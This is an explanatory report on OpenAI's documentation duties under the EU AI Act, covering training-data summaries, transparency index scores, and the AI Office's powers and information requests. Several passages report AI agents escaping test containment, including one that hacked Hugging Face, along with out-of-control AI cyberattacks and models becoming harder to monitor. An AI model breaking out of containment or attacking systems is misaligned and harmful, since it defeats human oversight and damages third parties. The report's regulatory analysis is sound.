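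The lifecycle argument is much weaker for GPT-OSS and Sora 2. OpenAI has published no summary for an earlier open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) or video model from which they might descend. Releasing GPT-OSS openly does not remove the need for a summary either, because the exemption for open-source models does not cover it.

GPT-5, the model that prompted the first criticism, is on neither of AIAL's lists. The researchers have found no summary for it, but they do not count it as missing one. This may be an oversight, perhaps connected with their use of GPT-5's release date for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 does not cover GPT-5, because it applies only to GPT-5.2 and later releases, and OpenAI states in it that GPT-5.2 is not a modification of an earlier model. GPT-5 also came out too late for the 2027 deadline that applies to older models, so its summary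 was due on 7 August 2025 and still appears to be missing.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest outside measure of OpenAI's openness, but it does not test compliance with EU law. Since 2023, a group of mostly American academics has used it to score AI companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company discloses enough. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies. Its indicators cover the resources used to build a model (34), the model itself (30), and its distribution and use (36). Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest the results.

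OpenAI was one of seven companies that submitted their own reports, and the researchers scored it on o3, its leading model in May 2025. It was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36 points, and its score was 14 points lower than in 2024. In 2023 it scored 48 (Fortune, 2023), ranking second among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, but by 2025 it had fallen to fifth.

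The fall in points exaggerates any change in OpenAI's behaviour. Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the indicators in 2025, tightened others, and kept only nine unchanged. The average score fell from 58 to about 41. OpenAI's decline relative to the other companies is better evidence of a change, since all of them were scored on the same revised indicators.

Many of the indicators in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) match entries in the Model Documentation Form, including model size, architecture, the amount of training data, training compute, training time and energy. The overlap may not be accidental, because Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's lead researchers, was also vice-chair of the group that drafted the Transparency chapter. The Index gave OpenAI at most 3 of the 34 points for the resources used to build o3, and none for basic information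 about the model. Google, Amazon and Mistral also scored nothing for basic model information.

None of this shows that OpenAI broke the Transparency chapter. A company could complete every entry in the form, publish none of them, and score zero on the matching indicators while still meeting its commitment. OpenAI released o3 before 2 August 2025, so its documentation for that model is not due until August 2027.

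Signing the Code has so far made little visible difference to what companies publish. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes a similar comparison of 39 models, 18 of them from signatories.

| Average documentation score | Signatories | Non-signatories |
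|---|---|---|
| Overall | 27.6 | 26.3 |
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Compute and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

Non-signatories probably disclosed more about training and compute because a larger share of their models are open-weight, and developers of such models tend to publish more technical detail. The comparison therefore does not show that signing makes companies more secretive. But customers and researchers cannot assume that a company that signs will publish more about how it built its models.

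## What the AI Office and downstream companies have asked for

Unlike outside researchers, the AI Office and downstream providers can ask OpenAI for the Model Documentation. By December 2026, the AI Office had sent OpenAI formal questions, and OpenAI had replied. The questions made public are about security and AI agents that escaped from tests, not about the Model Documentation.

### How the AI Office can get the documentation

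In the first year, the AI Office relied on cooperation. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, called its approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that information requests and access to models would "become mandatory" from August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Until then, OpenAI could decline to hand over a document without risking a fine. It is not known whether the AI Office informally asked for OpenAI's Model Documentation during that year.

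Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to require providers to supply information. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can request the documentation that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, or any other information it needs to assess compliance. A single request can therefore cover both the Model Documentation under Article 53 and the safety records that Article 55 requires for models with systemic risk. The request must mention the fines for a false answer. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

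If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access it can demand. This can include the model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

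An evaluation would help check only some of the Model Documentation. Evaluators with access to the parameters could count them and compare the result with OpenAI's figure. But they could not tell from the finished model how much energy or computing power its training used, so the AI Office would still depend on OpenAI's records for those entries.

The Commission can also request corrective measures under *Article 93, EU AI Act*. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk in the dialogue before such a request, the article lets the Commission make the offer binding and close the matter. This option covers only systemic risks, so OpenAI probably could not use it to settle a dispute about incomplete documentation.

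The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to OpenAI because its turnover is well above €500 million, the point at which the two limits are equal. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, fails to comply with a request for information, ignores a corrective measure or refuses access for an evaluation.

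The same maximum fine applies to supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". This matters for the Model Documentation because the AI Office would find many of the entries hard to check. If a provider wrote its documentation months after releasing a model but told the AI Office that the documentation was ready on launch day, the provider would risk as large a fine as one that had no documentation.

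When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider any commitments the provider made in codes of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether these commitments should lower the fine. OpenAI could argue that signing the Code showed good faith, while the Commission could answer that a broken commitment makes the breach worse.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Virkkunen confirmed two days later, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

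Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers use physical security and cybersecurity to protect their models from theft by people or AI systems. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These subjects fall mainly under Article 55 and the Safety and Security chapter.

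She did not name the recipients, but said they included developers of the "most advanced" models. She said some providers did not receive a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A request is therefore not evidence that the AI Office suspected the recipient of breaking the law.

Euractiv also reported that the AI Office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said in an interview that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training content summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. These requests concern Article 53(1)(d) and the Copyright chapter, not the Transparency chapter.

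It is unclear whether OpenAI was among those companies. By late August it had published summaries for several models, but apparently not for GPT-5, GPT-OSS or Sora 2. The Commission may have contacted OpenAI about the missing summaries, or it may have written only to developers that had published no summaries.

The AI Office may also have asked about the Model Documentation in August. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received "additional questions" about Article 55, which implies that all recipients also got a common set. He also says the requests show that the AI Office expects providers to have drafted "the necessary documentation" by now. If the common questions covered Article 53, OpenAI may have had to describe its Model Documentation or hand it over. There is no more direct public evidence that the AI Office has looked at the subject.

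Mätzler gives the document's title as "Simple request for information". Euractiv reported that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 101 does not mention a second request, so sending one before imposing a fine may be the Commission's choice rather than a limit on its powers.

### The requests that named OpenAI

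OpenAI's name became public in October. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), Virkkunen said this in an interview with the news agency dpa and added that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

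On the same day, Virkkunen told the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, that the first requests covered three topics. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one was security, including whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen again listed security, outside evaluation and monitoring, without naming any company. These are the topics she described in August, so OpenAI was very probably among the first recipients.

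According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about "loss-of-control incidents", which included questions from the panel. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, any effects on the EU, and any changes the companies had made to their risk assessment and safety practices. The best-known case at OpenAI was an agent that escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

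Reports give different dates for the requests, probably because there were at least two rounds. The panel contributed its questions after a meeting on 9 October, so they cannot have been part of the August requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, dates the requests about the incidents to October. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report that the Commission had asked both companies for "additional information", including about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This may have been the October request or a further one.

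| Request | Subject | Did OpenAI receive it? | Main duties concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2026 | security, outside evaluation, monitoring after release | very probably, from Virkkunen's statements | Article 55; Safety and Security chapter |
| Reported on 26 August 2026 | copyright and missing training content summaries | unknown | Article 53(1)(c) and (d); Copyright chapter |
| After 9 October 2026 | escapes from containment, effects in the EU, changes to safety practices | yes, confirmed by the Commission | Article 55; Safety and Security chapter |

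OpenAI has answered at least one of these requests. A spokesperson for the Commission told Bloomberg in early December that it was "currently assessing the replies" from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI has disclosed what OpenAI's reply contained. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. The legal basis for proceedings is uncertain, because the incidents happened during testing and the AI Act exempts research.

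### The documents that the AI Office found insufficient

Constantin cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) as reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and then sent its formal requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives the same account of the Euronews story. Neither Constantin nor Bot Mutiny identifies the documents, so the report may not bear directly on OpenAI's documentation. Both rely on Euronews and do not independently confirm its report.

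The documents were more likely about the incidents than about how OpenAI built its models. Euronews linked the requests to the incidents, and OpenAI had already reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. That article was about a different incident, which OpenAI had not formally reported. In it, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was in contact with OpenAI and other developers about planned changes to their alignment and control techniques. OpenAI could also have volunteered its Model Documentation before any formal request, but no report suggests that it did.

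"Insufficient" may also mean only that the AI Office had questions the documents did not answer, not that the documents fell short of a legal standard.

### Downstream providers

Reports on the AI Office's enforcement do not mention any downstream provider that asked OpenAI for its documentation, complained about the response or reported the company through the AI Office's channel. It is therefore unknown whether OpenAI answers supplementary requests within the Code's 14-day limit.

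Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a reporting channel for downstream providers and separate tools for complaints and whistleblowers. Article 89(2) of the AI Act also gives downstream providers the right to lodge complaints. If the Commission opens proceedings because of such a complaint, the implementing regulation on proceedings requires it to hear the complainant before closing them.

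The lack of public complaints is weak evidence that customers are satisfied. A company that depends on OpenAI's models may not want a public dispute with OpenAI, and many customers may never have asked for the documentation because they can already read most of it on OpenAI's website.

### How much the documents could reveal

The AI Office may have an incomplete understanding of a company's safety claims even with full access to its documents. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press, Martino Lena (2026) argues that these claims depend on judgments about what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. The Code sets the stages at which providers must disclose information, but in her view it lets them decide what is relevant, so a company can comply and still reveal little.

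Martino Lena's main example is the system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, which makes its abilities harder to measure, because a refusal could mean the model was either unable or unwilling to help. OpenAI counted each refusal as if the model had completed the task. This reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability but may exaggerate what the model can do. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible, but she objects that the system card presents it like any other technical detail and that no rule requires OpenAI to identify it as a choice.

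She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where such judgments arise. Providers would have to record what they decided at each point and why, and the AI Office could then compare their records.

The argument applies more to the Safety and Security chapter than to the Transparency chapter. Much of the Model Documentation consists of facts, such as the number of parameters or the energy used in training, and the main question is whether these are correct. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power, and the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

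### No official finding on OpenAI's documentation

As of early December 2026, the Commission has not announced any finding on whether OpenAI's Model Documentation complies with the AI Act or the Code. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information", so it had not yet opened formal proceedings against OpenAI on any subject.

Before it could fine OpenAI, the Commission would have to open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. OpenAI could challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. If the Commission found no grounds for a fine, it would close the case by a formal decision, but could reopen it if OpenAI had supplied incomplete or misleading information. The proceedings that Bloomberg's sources expect would concern the escaped agents, so the case might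 end without a ruling on the Model Documentation.
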